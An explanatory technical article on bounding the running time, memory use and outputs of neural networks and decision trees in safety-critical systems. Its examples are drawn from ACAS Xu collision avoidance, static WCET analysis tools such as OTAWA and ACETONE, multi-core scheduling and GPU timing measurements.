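# Worst-case bounds on the time, memory and behaviour of machine learning components

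## What a worst-case bound claims

A worst-case bound is a limit on a program's running time, memory use or output that holds, under stated assumptions, for every input the program may receive and every state its computer may be in. Engineers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have long had to produce such limits for ordinary software before it goes into service. Neural networks now do some of the same work, but their behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. How much of the guarantee carries over to them depends a good deal on whether the limit is on time, memory or output.

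All of these limits matter in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it must advise either a turn (left or right, gentle or sharp) or "clear of conflict", which means carry on. Its designers originally stored the advice as a table of scores, which took up more than 2 GB even after they thinned it 180-fold. That is too much for the certified computers that aircraft already carry, though under 120 MB would fit. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a neural network, trained to imitate the table, that takes up only 2.4 MB.

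Time is harder to bound. One pass through that network took 0.6 milliseconds on average on a modern computer, so about 1,600 passes fit into a second. But a single advisory can need hundreds of passes, because up to 30 other aircraft may be near and the sensors leave several candidate positions for each. The onboard processor is also slower than the one in the test. If it is ten times slower, only about 160 passes fit into a second, and the advisory may come late. The team then replaced the large network with 45 small ones, which ran 3% faster than the table, but this comparison doesn't set an upper limit on the running time of either.

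To test the advice itself, Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters. Near mid-air collisions were slightly rarer with the final networks than with the table. They say plainly that this is no guarantee, because simulation can check millions of states and the network accepts far more.

### What the network computes

The ACAS Xu networks are feed-forward networks, meaning that the input passes once through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, one per node. To get a node's value, the program multiplies every number in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A very common choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which turns a negative number into zero and leaves a positive one alone. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*,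 write the step from one layer to the next as

$$z_i = \sigma_i(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $z_0$ is the input $x$, the matrix $W_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ holds the biases and $\sigma_i$ is the nonlinear function. Doing all the layers in order gives the network's output, $f(x)$. Training picks the weights and biases, and in the finished component they stay fixed.

For example, a toy network might have one input $x$, two hidden ReLU nodes with weights 1 and −1, no biases, and an output that adds the two nodes. It computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, so its graph is two straight lines that meet in a corner at x = 0. Each small ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a program for proving properties of such networks. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft,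 two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories. The best advisory gets the lowest score.

A pass through a network of this kind uses the same number of multiplications and additions for every input. If two passes take different times, the most likely cause is the machine running the network.

### Time, memory and output in the same form

Write $X$ for the set of allowed inputs and $S$ for the set of states the platform may be in, such as what its caches and buffers hold when the program starts. The claims are then that, for all $x$ in $X$ and all $s$ in $S$,

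$$T(x,s) \le B_T, \qquad M(x,s) \le B_M, \qquad f(x) \in Y.$$

$T$ is the running time, $M$ the memory in use, and $B_T$ and $B_M$ are fixed numbers. $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs.

Together, $X$ and $Y$ form a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for ACAS Xu. One requires that "clear of conflict" never get the best score when an intruder is straight ahead and closing fast. It applies to every input in which the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and pointing almost directly back at the aircraft, with both aircraft above a set speed. Because these inputs vary continuously, no test campaign could check them all, so the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work could not settle whether such a specification holds.

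The platform state $s$ does not appear in the output claim. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean (2019), in *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems*, note that hardware state can change a program's timing but not its results. (Whether the function $f$ that somebody analysed is the same function that runs on the device is a separate worry.)

The starting state $s$ matters a great deal in the time claim. On a processor with caches and pipelines, the time for a single instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude with the processor's state, as Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, the standard survey of the field. Graphics processors and other accelerators are even harder to predict. *MultiVic* (2025), which proposes a more predictable chip for neural networks, attributes this to their execution model and to interference,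 the delay to a program when other programs use the same memory or bus.

The stored weights take up only part of the memory $M$. *ANIRA* (2025), a study of neural networks in live audio, tested three common libraries for running networks and found that all three allocated and freed memory during computation. One also waited on locks and, with one of its models, opened files during the first pass. A memory bound has to cover the peak of these allocations. Each allocation also takes time, and how much depends on what memory is free.

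A proof of one claim does not support the others. A network can give the right advice too late, or bad advice on time. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) therefore treats stable outputs and reliable timing as independent properties.

### Averages, high-water marks and bounds

A program's worst-case execution time, or WCET, is the largest value that $T(x,s)$ can take. People quote several other figures as though they were the WCET, and a small set of invented timings helps to distinguish them.

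Suppose a control program runs 100 times a second and must finish each run within 10 milliseconds. An engineer times 1,000 runs and finds that 900 take 4 ms, 80 take 5 ms, 15 take 6 ms and 5 take 8 ms. The engineer has no way to see that one rare input would take 11 ms if it arrived while the cache was empty, or that nothing else takes longer than 8 ms.

| Figure | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
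| Average | 4.13 ms | Mean of the measured runs |
| 99th percentile | 6 ms | At least 99% of the measured runs took this long or less |
| High-water mark | 8 ms | Longest measured run |
| WCET | 11 ms | Longest possible run |
| Upper bound from analysis | 13 ms | No run takes longer, if the assumptions hold |
| Probabilistic WCET, at one in a million | 8 ms | In any permitted pattern of use, at most one run in a million takes longer |

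The engineer sees only the top three rows. Engineers in industry commonly add a margin to the high-water mark, say 20%, which here gives 9.6 ms. The program passes and goes into service, although a run can take 11 ms. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean describe the 20% margin as a matter of practice and judgement, with no guarantee that the result lies above the WCET. One measurement would be enough if the engineer knew the worst input and the worst starting state, but in general nobody does, and Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that measurement will usually underestimate the WCET.

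Averages are even further from a worst-case bound, but they are still what is usually reported for neural networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which pairs collision-avoidance networks with lookup tables with a view to certification, reports average running times of 20.2 ± 4.3 microseconds for its horizontal system and 46.4 ± 13.0 microseconds for its vertical one, measured over 5,000 samples per subsystem on a workstation. These results are encouraging, but they do not imply a bound on the running time on an aircraft's computer.

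For the last row of the table, assume someone has shown that the rare input and the empty cache coincide at most once in a million runs. At 100 runs a second, that still allows a late run about every three hours, so the probabilities of interest in practice are often much smaller, down to $10^{-15}$. A probabilistic WCET limits the long-run fraction of runs that exceed a time budget. It does not give the probability that the WCET has some value, since the WCET is a single number.

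A bound on how often runs are late does not limit how closely together the late runs occur. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean give the example of a program that cycles through four paths taking about 10, 20, 30 and 40 time units, each varying by up to 2. A randomly chosen run exceeds 32 units with probability 0.25, but the run after one of about 30 is certain to exceed 32. A system that can tolerate one late answer may not tolerate several in a row, so its designer may need to know more than the long-run frequency.

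### Sound, tight and complete

An analysis is sound if it never reports a false bound or property as true. For the invented program, 13 ms is a sound bound and 9.6 ms is not. *Real Time Spent on Real Time*, a first-hand history of one timing analysis, stresses that soundness is a yes-or-no property. Raising the unsound figure from 9.6 to 10.5 ms does not make it sounder, because it is still below the true worst case of 11 ms.

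Soundness alone is easy to achieve, though. Fifty seconds is a sound bound for the same program, but it is too loose to be useful. A bound also has to be tight, meaning close to the true worst case; Davis and Cucu-Grosjean suggest perhaps 10–20% above it. The 13 ms bound is 18% too high, which is within that range. But if the deadline were 12 ms instead of 10 ms, the program would always finish in time and the engineer could not use the bound to prove it. The engineer would then have to find a better analysis, rewrite the program or buy a faster processor that the program does not need.

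Airbus had this problem with its flight software. Its older method measured small pieces of code under the worst starting conditions engineers could arrange, then more or less added up the results. That worked while processors were simple. On a newer processor with caches, it was hard to be sure the sums were safe, and they were so high that Souyris, Le Pavec and colleagues call them useless in *Computing the Worst Case Execution Time of an Avionics Program*. Static analysis, which works from the code and a model of the processor without running the program, gave bounds about 25% above the measured times for one program and about 50% above for another. The true WCETs lie somewhere between the measured times and the bounds. For the second program, the new bounds fitted within the time available, unlike the old ones.

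Completeness comes up mostly with proofs about outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification or to find a counterexample. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. Liu and colleagues define this as never returning "unknown" and returning "violated" only when the property is false. A sound verifier can fail both requirements.

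In the toy network, when $x$ ranges from −1 to 1, the output |x| never exceeds 1, so it stays below 1.5. An analysis that bounds each hidden node separately finds that each lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5, just as the 13 ms bound was too loose to prove that the 12 ms deadline would be met. Many verifiers are designed to be incomplete in this way because it makes them faster.

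No method can find a time bound for every program, because such a method could also decide whether any given program ever stops. That task is called the halting problem, and it is provably unsolvable. Real-time programmers avoid this difficulty by writing only programs whose loops and recursion have fixed limits.

### What a bound takes for granted

Every bound depends on conditions, and even a correct proof may not protect anyone when they aren't met. One condition is the set of allowed inputs. The ACAS Xu specification above starts at 1,500 feet, so a proof of it does not cover an intruder at 1,499 feet.

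In timing analysis, restrictions on the inputs can be harder to spot. Jean, Girbal and colleagues, in *Safety Considerations for WCET Evaluation Methods in Avionic Equipment*, analyse a small program whose compiled code checks for numerical overflow at every step. If the analyst tells the tool that those checks never find an overflow, the analysis gets much simpler and the bound can be much lower. The bound then holds only for inputs that never cause an overflow, and someone has to show separately that the program will receive no others.

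A bound also depends on the hardware model. Jean and colleagues report that manufacturers describe processor cores in good detail, but timing models for the rest of the chip are coarser. The usual definition of the WCET also assumes that the program runs alone and without interruption. If a second program starts on a neighbouring core, the bound may no longer apply, even though the analysed code has not changed.

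A specification may also differ from what its writers intended. Katz and colleagues required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant and much slower intruder. Their verifier found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. They then judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory. The proof attempt had therefore exposed a poor specification. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because the proof succeeds without revealing the mistake.

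### Why the bound has to come first

Design time is the period before a component goes into service, while engineers can still change the code, the network or the processor. How much they need a bound by then depends on the consequences of a late answer. In a soft real-time system, lateness only degrades the service, as when a video stutters, so a good average response time may be enough. In a hard real-time system, such as an airbag controller, a missed deadline counts as a failure even if the answer is correct.

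Designers of hard real-time systems also rely on the bounds. One of the Airbus programs consists of 24 tasks that a clock starts one after another in a fixed order, and each must finish before the next tick. To show that this schedule works, the designers need an upper bound on the running time of every task. Designers often want rough bounds before the final hardware exists, so that they can divide up the available time and choose a suitably fast processor. Jean and colleagues see this as an advantage of analysis over measurement, because analysis can begin with an approximate model of the processor.

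Detecting an overrun in service is a poor substitute for bounding the running time beforehand. A timer can stop a program that overruns and keep the delay from spreading, but the aircraft still lacks its advisory for that second. A system with a bound still needs a fallback. In aviation, no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, and Jean and colleagues conclude that a system at the highest level of criticality must tolerate at least one missed deadline.

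## Time and memory bounds from static analysis of the code

The static analysis that gave Airbus its tighter time bounds also works on programs other than neural networks. It calculates upper bounds on how many times each piece of the program can run and how long each piece can take, then uses them to find the slowest path through the program.

### Blocks, edges and loop limits

The analyser first divides the program into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that the processor can enter only at the first instruction and leave only at the last. It then builds the control-flow graph by joining the blocks with an edge for each branch, call or return that can lead from one block to another. The graph contains every path the program can take and usually some that it can't, such as a path on which the same number is positive at one test and negative at the next. These extra paths can make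 the bound looser, but it remains sound.

A compiled program doesn't come with its control-flow graph. Some tools rebuild the graph by decoding the executable, which gets hard when the program computes the address of its next jump. Others run inside the compiler, where the graph is already available but the final addresses and the library code added by the linker are not. *LLTA* (Hölscher, Heider and Chen, 2026) describes an open-source analyser that takes the graph from the compiler and then checks it against the finished executable.

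The analyser also needs the iteration limit of every loop. A compiler can often work out the limit of a simple counting loop. For other loops, the programmer has to write the limit into the source code, and the calculated bound will be too low if that limit is too low.

### Caches and pipelines

On a very simple processor, the execution time of a block is the sum of the instruction times in the manual. Hölscher and colleagues tested one such chip, the MSP430, and every instruction they timed took exactly the documented number of cycles.

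If the processor has a cache, the analyser also has to track what the cache could hold at each point in the program. The "must" analysis lists the memory lines that are in the cache whichever path the program took, so an access to one of them is a certain hit. Where two paths meet, it keeps only the lines on both lists. The "may" analysis lists the lines that could be in the cache on at least one path, so an access to any other line is a certain miss. An access to a line on the "may" list but not the "must" list could be a hit or a miss. LLTA counts every access as a miss unless it can prove a hit.

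The cache is usually empty on the first iteration of a loop and filled on later ones. A single description of the cache for all iterations would have to treat every iteration as the first, so most analysers keep two, one for the first iteration and one for the rest.

Assuming a cache miss when in doubt is unsafe on some processors. The Motorola ColdFire 5307 predicts which way a branch will go and fetches instructions in advance. After a cache hit, it has time to fetch from the wrong side of the branch and push useful lines out of the cache, but after a miss it doesn't have time to do this. A hit can therefore lead to a longer run than a miss, which Wilhelm and colleagues call a timing anomaly. On such a processor, the analyser has to follow both possibilities whenever it can't tell whether an access will hit or miss, and the number of states can become very large.

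The bounds also depend on the processor model being correct. Hölscher and colleagues built their models by timing instructions on the real chips and using experiments to work out how the undocumented caches behave. They do not claim that the models are correct, and they note that an error in one would go unnoticed and affect every bound computed with it.

### The longest path as an integer program

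Even a small program can have too many paths to list. A loop that runs 50 times with a two-way branch inside has $2^{50}$ paths, about a million billion. Analysers avoid listing them by using only the number of times each block runs, not the order.

Let $c_i$ be the time bound for block $i$, $x_i$ the number of times it runs, and $y_e$ the number of times the program follows edge $e$. The analyser then solves an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem over whole numbers:

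$$\text{maximise } \sum_i c_i x_i$$

$$\text{subject to } x_i = \sum_{e \text{ into } i} y_e = \sum_{e \text{ out of } i} y_e, \qquad y_{\text{start}} = 1, \qquad y_{\text{back}} \le n \, y_{\text{enter}}.$$

The first constraint requires the program to enter and leave each block the same number of times. The second requires the program to start once. The third limits the program to following each loop's edge back to the top at most $n$ times for each time it enters the loop from outside. The maximum under these constraints is the WCET bound.

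Take the code for one ReLU node with 50 inputs, with invented costs for each block.

| Block | Cycles | Most runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the sum to the bias | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Test whether inputs remain | 3 | 51 | 153 |
| Multiply an input by its weight and add | 17 | 50 | 850 |
| Test whether the sum is negative | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Replace a negative sum with zero | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Store the result | 5 | 1 | 5 |

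The bound is 1,020 cycles. The program skips the fifth block when the sum is positive, but the solver includes that block to maximize the cycle count.

The gap between such bounds and real running times varies widely between programs. Hölscher and colleagues ran 37 small benchmark programs on an ESP32-C6, a cheap commercial chip. For matrix multiplication, the bound was 143,211 cycles, 43% above the longest measured run of 99,815. For a cosine transform, which also has fixed loops, the bound was 13% above the longest measured run. For a quicksort program, it was more than 360 times the measured time. Other inputs might account for part of that difference, since each program ran only on its one built-in input and sorting time depends on the data. No measurement exceeded a bound that the analysis tool had reported as sound. On another chip, the MSP430, the tool flagged eight bounds as unsound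 because it couldn't analyse some library routines, and measurements exceeded five of them.

### A neural network as a program

The code for a feed-forward network looks much more like the matrix program than the sorting program. It consists of nested loops over the layers, the nodes in each layer and the inputs to each node. The layer sizes fix every loop count, and almost no branches depend on the data. ReLU contains one that does, but its two sides take nearly the same time to run.

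The usual software for running networks hides this simple structure. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, name three obstacles to static analysis: interpreters, operating systems and general-purpose code that can run many different networks. They avoid all three by turning each network trained in Keras, a popular training framework, into plain C code that can run only that network.

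One of the small ACAS Xu networks shows how far simple arithmetic goes. Each of its six hidden layers has 50 nodes, so the number of multiply-adds in one pass is

$$5 \times 50 + 5 \times (50 \times 50) + 50 \times 5 = 13{,}000.$$

The network has one weight for each multiply-add and one bias for each of the 305 nodes after the input, for a total of 13,305 parameters. At 4 bytes each, they take up about 53 kB.

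If a multiply-add takes at most 20 cycles, including its share of the loop, 13,000 of them take at most 260,000 cycles, or 2.6 ms at 100 MHz. The invented cycle counts for the blocks above also give 20 cycles per multiply-add, and the remaining work for each node brings the total to 266,070 cycles, or 2.66 ms. The ReLU branches can change the running time by at most 600 cycles, about 0.2%. About 375 passes fit into a second, which might only just be enough for one advisory.

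The 20 cycles are an assumption, though, and cache misses could easily make it too low. Suppose the cache fetches 32 bytes at a time, enough for eight parameters, and a miss takes 347 cycles, the figure LLTA uses for the ESP32-C6. Reading every parameter once from slow memory then causes about 1,660 misses, which add 577,000 cycles and more than triple the bound. If the analyser can't prove that the other seven parameters in each fetch are hits, it has to count all 13,305 reads as misses, and the bound grows to about 49 ms for the same network and chip.

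In *Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues analysed a network that removes background noise from speech, running on Patmos, a processor designed for predictable timing. The worst-case bound on its running time was 64.4 million cycles, about 2.25 times the measured time. The analyser couldn't prove that any data access would hit the cache, and data accesses account for 57% of the bound.

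### How much the arithmetic costs

Pearce and colleagues applied their method to a network that steers a model racing car and must produce an output every 100 ms. On a 50 MHz Patmos processor, the bound on its running time was 82.83 ms with fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an implied decimal point. With floating-point numbers the bound was 3,235 ms, so only the fixed-point version was guaranteed to meet the deadline. Switching from fixed-point to floating-point numbers also raised the bound for LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, from 752 ms to over 30 seconds. Pearce and colleagues attributed these increases to the difficulty of predicting how long floating-point calculations take.

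A team from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, Airbus and the computer science institute IRIT analysed the same ACAS Xu network as in the worked example. They published their bound in ETR's *Session des doctorants* (2021), the proceedings of a doctoral session on real-time systems. Using OTAWA, an open-source WCET tool, with one of its built-in ARM processor models, they obtained a bound of 29,349,530 cycles, over 100 times the estimate above.

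| Network | Arithmetic | Bound in cycles | Cycles per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, invented costs | Unspecified | 266,070 | 20 |
| Noise suppression (Cerioli and colleagues) | 8-bit integers | 64.4 million | about 21 |
| Racing car (Pearce and colleagues) | Fixed point | 4.1 million | 170 |
| Racing car (Pearce and colleagues) | Floating point | 162 million | 6,650 |
| ACAS Xu (ETR) | 32-bit floating point | 29.3 million | 2,260 |

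Floating-point arithmetic probably explains only part of the ETR figure. For another ACAS Xu network, whose layers narrow from 128 nodes to 16, the team's bound was 137 million cycles in floating point and still 91 million with integers. This network needs 2.1 times as many multiply-adds as the first, but its floating-point bound is 4.7 times as high. The loops may be responsible. The team used the same 93 lines of C for every network, so a single nest of loops handled all the layers. If the limit on those loops was the size of the widest layer, the analysis counted every layer as having 128 nodes.

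There is also some doubt about what the figure covers. The paper describes the analysis as done over 1,000 test samples. If the analysed code looped through all of them, one pass would take at most 29,350 cycles, or 2.3 per multiply-add, which looks too fast for floating-point code on a small processor. The published number is therefore best treated as evidence that the code can be analysed, not as a guide to how long ACAS Xu takes.

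### ACETONE

That work grew into ACETONE, a code generator for avionics. It reads the description of a trained feed-forward network and writes equivalent C code, which OTAWA can then analyse. Aircraft certification requires that engineers be able to trace the code back to the network's description and compute the code's WCET. In *ACETONE*, De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022) presented the generator as a way to meet both demands.

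The team uses tests to check that the generated program is equivalent to the Keras model. ONERA's public code repository, *ACETONE*, includes scripts that run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs. In the 2021 tests, the program and Keras gave identical outputs for 1,000 inputs to the first ACAS Xu network. For the narrowing network, the largest difference was 0.0046, which the team couldn't yet explain.

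De Albuquerque Silva and colleagues compared ACETONE with Keras2c, which is separate from the 2020 pipeline of the same name by Pearce and colleagues, and with uTVM, a version of a machine learning compiler for small devices without an operating system. In earlier tests, in 2021, OTAWA couldn't bound the execution time of the Keras2c code because it called library functions whose loop limits nobody had supplied. However, the Keras2c code ran on average 18 times faster than ACETONE's for one ACAS Xu network and 25 times faster for the other. The team called this "slightly better" and warned that its way of measuring time was not at all reliable.

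By 2023 the team had run ACETONE on ACAS Xu, two image classifiers and an audio network, and judged it competitive overall. It was weakest at convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image and accounts for most of the computation in many vision networks. In *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023) rewrote convolution as a matrix multiplication, which cut measured times by 50% on average. They then divided the matrices into blocks that fit the processor's caches and vector registers, and reported an average cut of 98%. Using formulas to choose the block sizes removed up to 60% of the cache misses.

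The faster code is harder to bound because its speed depends on what stays in the cache. The thesis that came out of this work, summarised in ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2024), gives a method for precisely predicting the number of memory accesses and cache misses. It presents the method as preparation for a static WCET analysis, so the 98% gain applies to measured time and not yet to guaranteed time.

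### Spreading a network over four cores

Aircraft makers are moving from single-core to multi-core processors and are not yet ready to fly dedicated accelerators. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues therefore divide the layers of a network among ordinary cores in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026). They treat each layer as a task with a WCET bound and each connection between layers as a possible delay for moving data. Before generating code, they fix which core runs which layer and in what order. A layer can't start until its inputs have arrived, and once started it runs to the end.

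Finding the shortest schedule is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. An existing formulation found no schedule within an hour on the team's random test graphs. The team's own formulation found at least one in every case tried with 20 or 50 tasks, though with 50 it took 54 minutes or more on average. For the real network, the team used a faster heuristic, which sometimes runs the same layer on several cores so that no core has to wait for another to send the result.

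That network was based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with modules that split into four independent branches. OTAWA bounded each layer separately, and the layers take at most $2.90 \times 10^{10}$ cycles when run one after another. The four-core bound adds up the layer bounds on each core and, wherever cores have to wait for each other, continues from the largest total. It came to $2.68 \times 10^{10}$ cycles, only 8% lower, because two early convolutions make up 83% of the sequential bound and have no branches to run in parallel. In the part of the network that does have branches, the bound fell by 46%, from $4.81 \times 10^9$ to $2.60 \times 10^9$ cycles.

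The team then ran the code on a Texas Instruments Keystone II, a chip with four ARM Cortex-A15 cores. The measured total fell from $2.42 \times 10^9$ to $2.22 \times 10^9$ cycles, again about 8%, and the time for the branching part fell by 31%. The layer times suggest a smaller overall gain, because they barely changed outside the branching part and the saving inside it is less than 4% of the total. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues attribute the shortfall from 46% to 31% to a check in the generated code that makes a core wait to send new data until the receiver has read the old data. A bound for the real chip would have to include these waits.

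Static analysis has not yet produced a time bound for the code on the Keystone II, because OTAWA has no model of that chip. The team instead compiled and analysed the code for a different ARM chip, the lpc2138. The resulting bound is 12 times the measured time, but the two numbers are for different processors, so the ratio doesn't show whether the bound is tight, or even whether it is safe for the Keystone II. The team does not compare the two numbers and uses the analysis only to estimate the gain from running in parallel. The lack of a suitable processor model is a common problem among open tools. According to Hölscher and colleagues, most of them model generic processors rather than chips that people can buy, while aiT, the main industrial tool for complex processors, is closed and priced for the certification market.

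The other gap is interference between cores, which Aït-Aïssa and colleagues do not analyse but cover with a margin on every layer's bound. In their measurements, copying in the input took 3.4 times as long when all four cores did it at once. This step is a tiny part of the total time, but most other layers hardly slowed down, so a margin chosen from them would have been far too small for it. A sound margin needs an argument about the worst delay that the other cores can cause.

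### Memory

Memory is easier to bound than time, provided that the program allocates no more memory while it runs. A generated C program can declare every weight and intermediate result as a fixed-size array. The linker then adds up the sizes and reports an error if the program doesn't fit, so developers find the problem before deployment. Four of Hölscher and colleagues' benchmarks failed this way on the MSP430, where the compiler could use only 4 KiB of working memory.

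ACETONE stores its layer outputs in fixed arrays. Keras2c needs dynamic allocation for large networks, so its peak memory use depends on what happens during the run. The generator by Cerioli and colleagues offers both options. They recommend dynamic allocation for large networks because fixed arrays, though fast and predictable, make those networks slow to compile. Their noise-suppression network has about 3 million parameters and didn't fit into the 2 MiB of fast memory on their board, so they moved it to a larger memory chip. The time bound has to use that chip's access times.

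A program doesn't have to keep every layer's output until the end. In a network without branches, each layer reads only the output of the one before, so two buffers can take turns. With $b$ bytes per number and $|z_i|$ numbers in layer $i$, the peak is

$$M = M_{\text{code}} + M_{\text{weights}} + b \cdot \max_i \left( |z_{i-1}| + |z_i| \right) + M_{\text{stack}}.$$

For the ACAS Xu network, the two buffers take 400 bytes, while keeping the outputs of all the layers would take 1,240. This saving is small next to the 53 kB of weights, but it matters more for image networks, whose intermediate results can be larger than their weights. If the network has branches, an output must stay in memory until the last layer that needs it has finished. The order of the layers is known in advance, so a planning program can work out when each output is needed and let two outputs share an address only if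 those periods don't overlap.

Running on several cores uses up some of the savings. ACETONE needs one flag and one shared array for each direction between each pair of cores, which makes 24 variables for four cores and 760 for twenty. Using the same array for every message from one core to another saves memory, but it means the sender may have to wait for the previous message to be read.

The stack is the part of memory where functions keep their temporary data, and it grows each time one function calls another. Bounding it again means finding the longest path, this time through the graph of calls and measured in bytes instead of cycles. Suppose the main function uses 80 bytes and calls either a copying routine that uses 200 or a layer routine that uses 120, which in turn calls a mathematical function that uses 64. The two paths need 280 and 264 bytes, so the bound is 280, plus whatever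 interrupts may add. Recursion needs a depth limit, just as loops need a count. Cerioli and colleagues set aside 32 KB for the stack, but proving that a program stays within that space takes a calculation like this one.

### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests to its input, such as whether a speed is above some threshold, and each outcome determines the next test or the final result. Unlike in a feed-forward network, every branch depends on the data. The time is still easy to bound, because the number of tests for any input can't exceed the depth of the tree.

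Branches do leave room for improvement, as Hölscher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *WCDT*, found. When a processor reaches a branch, it can either carry on with the next instruction or jump elsewhere. Jumping costs more, since the processor has to discard instructions it has already fetched and may also miss the cache. The team used a static analyser, LLVMTA, to bound the time for every path through a set of randomly generated trees, which took nearly eight days for the largest, with 4,880 paths. They then fitted a simple formula. For trees of depth 10, a path with $d$ questions and $t$ jumps takes about

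$$235.5 + 27.4\,d + 8.8\,t \text{ cycles.}$$

A programmer can choose which answer to each question leads to a jump, but can't change the number of questions without changing the model. Suppose that carrying on takes 2 units and jumping takes 3. Below the first question, one side of the tree needs at most 2 more units and the other at most 3. The worst case is 3 + 3 = 6 units if the slower side gets the jump, but only 5 if the faster side gets it, since both sides then come to 5. The team's algorithm makes this choice at every question, starting from the bottom of the tree, and they prove that the result is the best possible according to the formula.

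The optimised layout was tested on trees trained on ten public data sets. For deep trees, LLVMTA's bounds were 2% to 17% higher with the ordinary layout than with the optimised one, depending on the data set. An existing method that aims only at average speed did almost as well, and in four cases better. One likely reason is that trees tend to grow deepest where the training data is densest, so the slowest paths are often also the most frequently used.

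All of these bounds assume a single core that handles instructions strictly in order, caches that discard the least recently used line, and memory with a constant delay. The team chose this design because it provably rules out timing anomalies. They also switched off compiler optimisation, which tends to make the analysis harder and its bounds looser. On a chip that breaks any of these assumptions, the better layout may still help, but the bound no longer holds.

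## Measured execution times and hardware built for predictable timing

Large neural networks often run on graphics processors (GPUs), or on chips where several cores and accelerators share one memory. According to Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange (2025), in *Bounding the WCET of a GPU Thread Block with a Multi-Phase Representation*, computing a static bound on a GPU program's running time still has no generally accepted solution. Engineers therefore measure running times or look for hardware whose timing varies less.

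### Where static analysis stalls

A GPU runs the same function in hundreds or thousands of threads at once. The programmer groups the threads into blocks, and the GPU assigns each block to one of its streaming multiprocessors. Within a block, the hardware groups threads into warps, usually of 32, that execute the same instruction in the same cycle. If threads in a warp take different sides of a branch, the warp executes both sides one after the other. While one warp waits for data, the multiprocessor issues instructions from another. The function ends only when its last thread does, so a bound on its execution time has to cover every way the multiprocessor might interleave the warps.

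Jeanmougin and colleagues bound the execution time of a single GPU thread block. They divide each warp's execution into active phases, when it is starting instructions, and idle phases, when it is only waiting. They then add the active phases of all the other warps to the time that one warp takes alone. The bound holds for any scheduler that is never idle while a warp is ready. On 583 function calls from a standard benchmark suite, with a realistic memory delay, the bound was on average 12% or 15% above the simulated time, depending on the scheduler. The largest gap under any setting was 72%.

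These figures come from a simulator, because manufacturers don't publish enough about their chips. The simulated GPU is simplified so that memory requests never delay each other, and that assumption alone made the benchmarks run 2.3 times as fast on average. The team also took each warp's path from a recorded run, since no existing analysis finds the worst path through a GPU program. The simulations showed timing anomalies like the ColdFire's. One benchmark ran 1% faster with a single sub-unit of the multiprocessor switched on than with all four, so an analyst can't assume that using more hardware is faster.

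Execution times are also harder to predict when programs share a GPU. In a car, one network may be detecting objects while another is still learning on the same GPU. Zhang and Mueller point out in *curtSCHED* that the GPU's scheduling policy is fixed and that a program can't interrupt its own GPU functions once they have started. *GCAPS* (2024) contains what appears to be the first formal analysis of worst-case response times under the default NVIDIA driver, which lets programs take turns. This kind of analysis requires a bound on each program's own GPU time, which has to be obtained separately.

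The CPU can also cause delays, because it normally starts every pass. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) timed 50,000 passes of the image classifier EfficientNet-B0. They reserved a CPU core for launching the passes and kept the other cores busy with file and memory operations. The median pass took 0.83 ms, but the slowest took about 98 ms longer than the fastest. If such a stall happens once in 50,000 passes, a test of 1,000 passes has about a 2% chance of catching it.

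### Measurements under load

A high-water mark depends on what else the chip was doing during the test. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* varied this background load on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small NVIDIA computer whose CPU and GPU share memory. The computer ran MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on the GPU with 16-bit numbers and on the CPU with 32-bit numbers. The deadline was 100 ms, to represent a device that runs ten times a second. Each condition had ten trials of 500 passes. The combined load kept the CPU 75% busy, filled half the memory, ran four Bluetooth connections and wrote to disk.

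| Network runs on | Other load | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | None | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms |
| GPU | Combined | 10.6 ms | 10.9 ms |
| CPU | None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU | CPU 25% busy | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU | CPU 75% busy | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| CPU | CPU 100% busy | 70.9 ms | 117.0 ms |
| CPU | Combined | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

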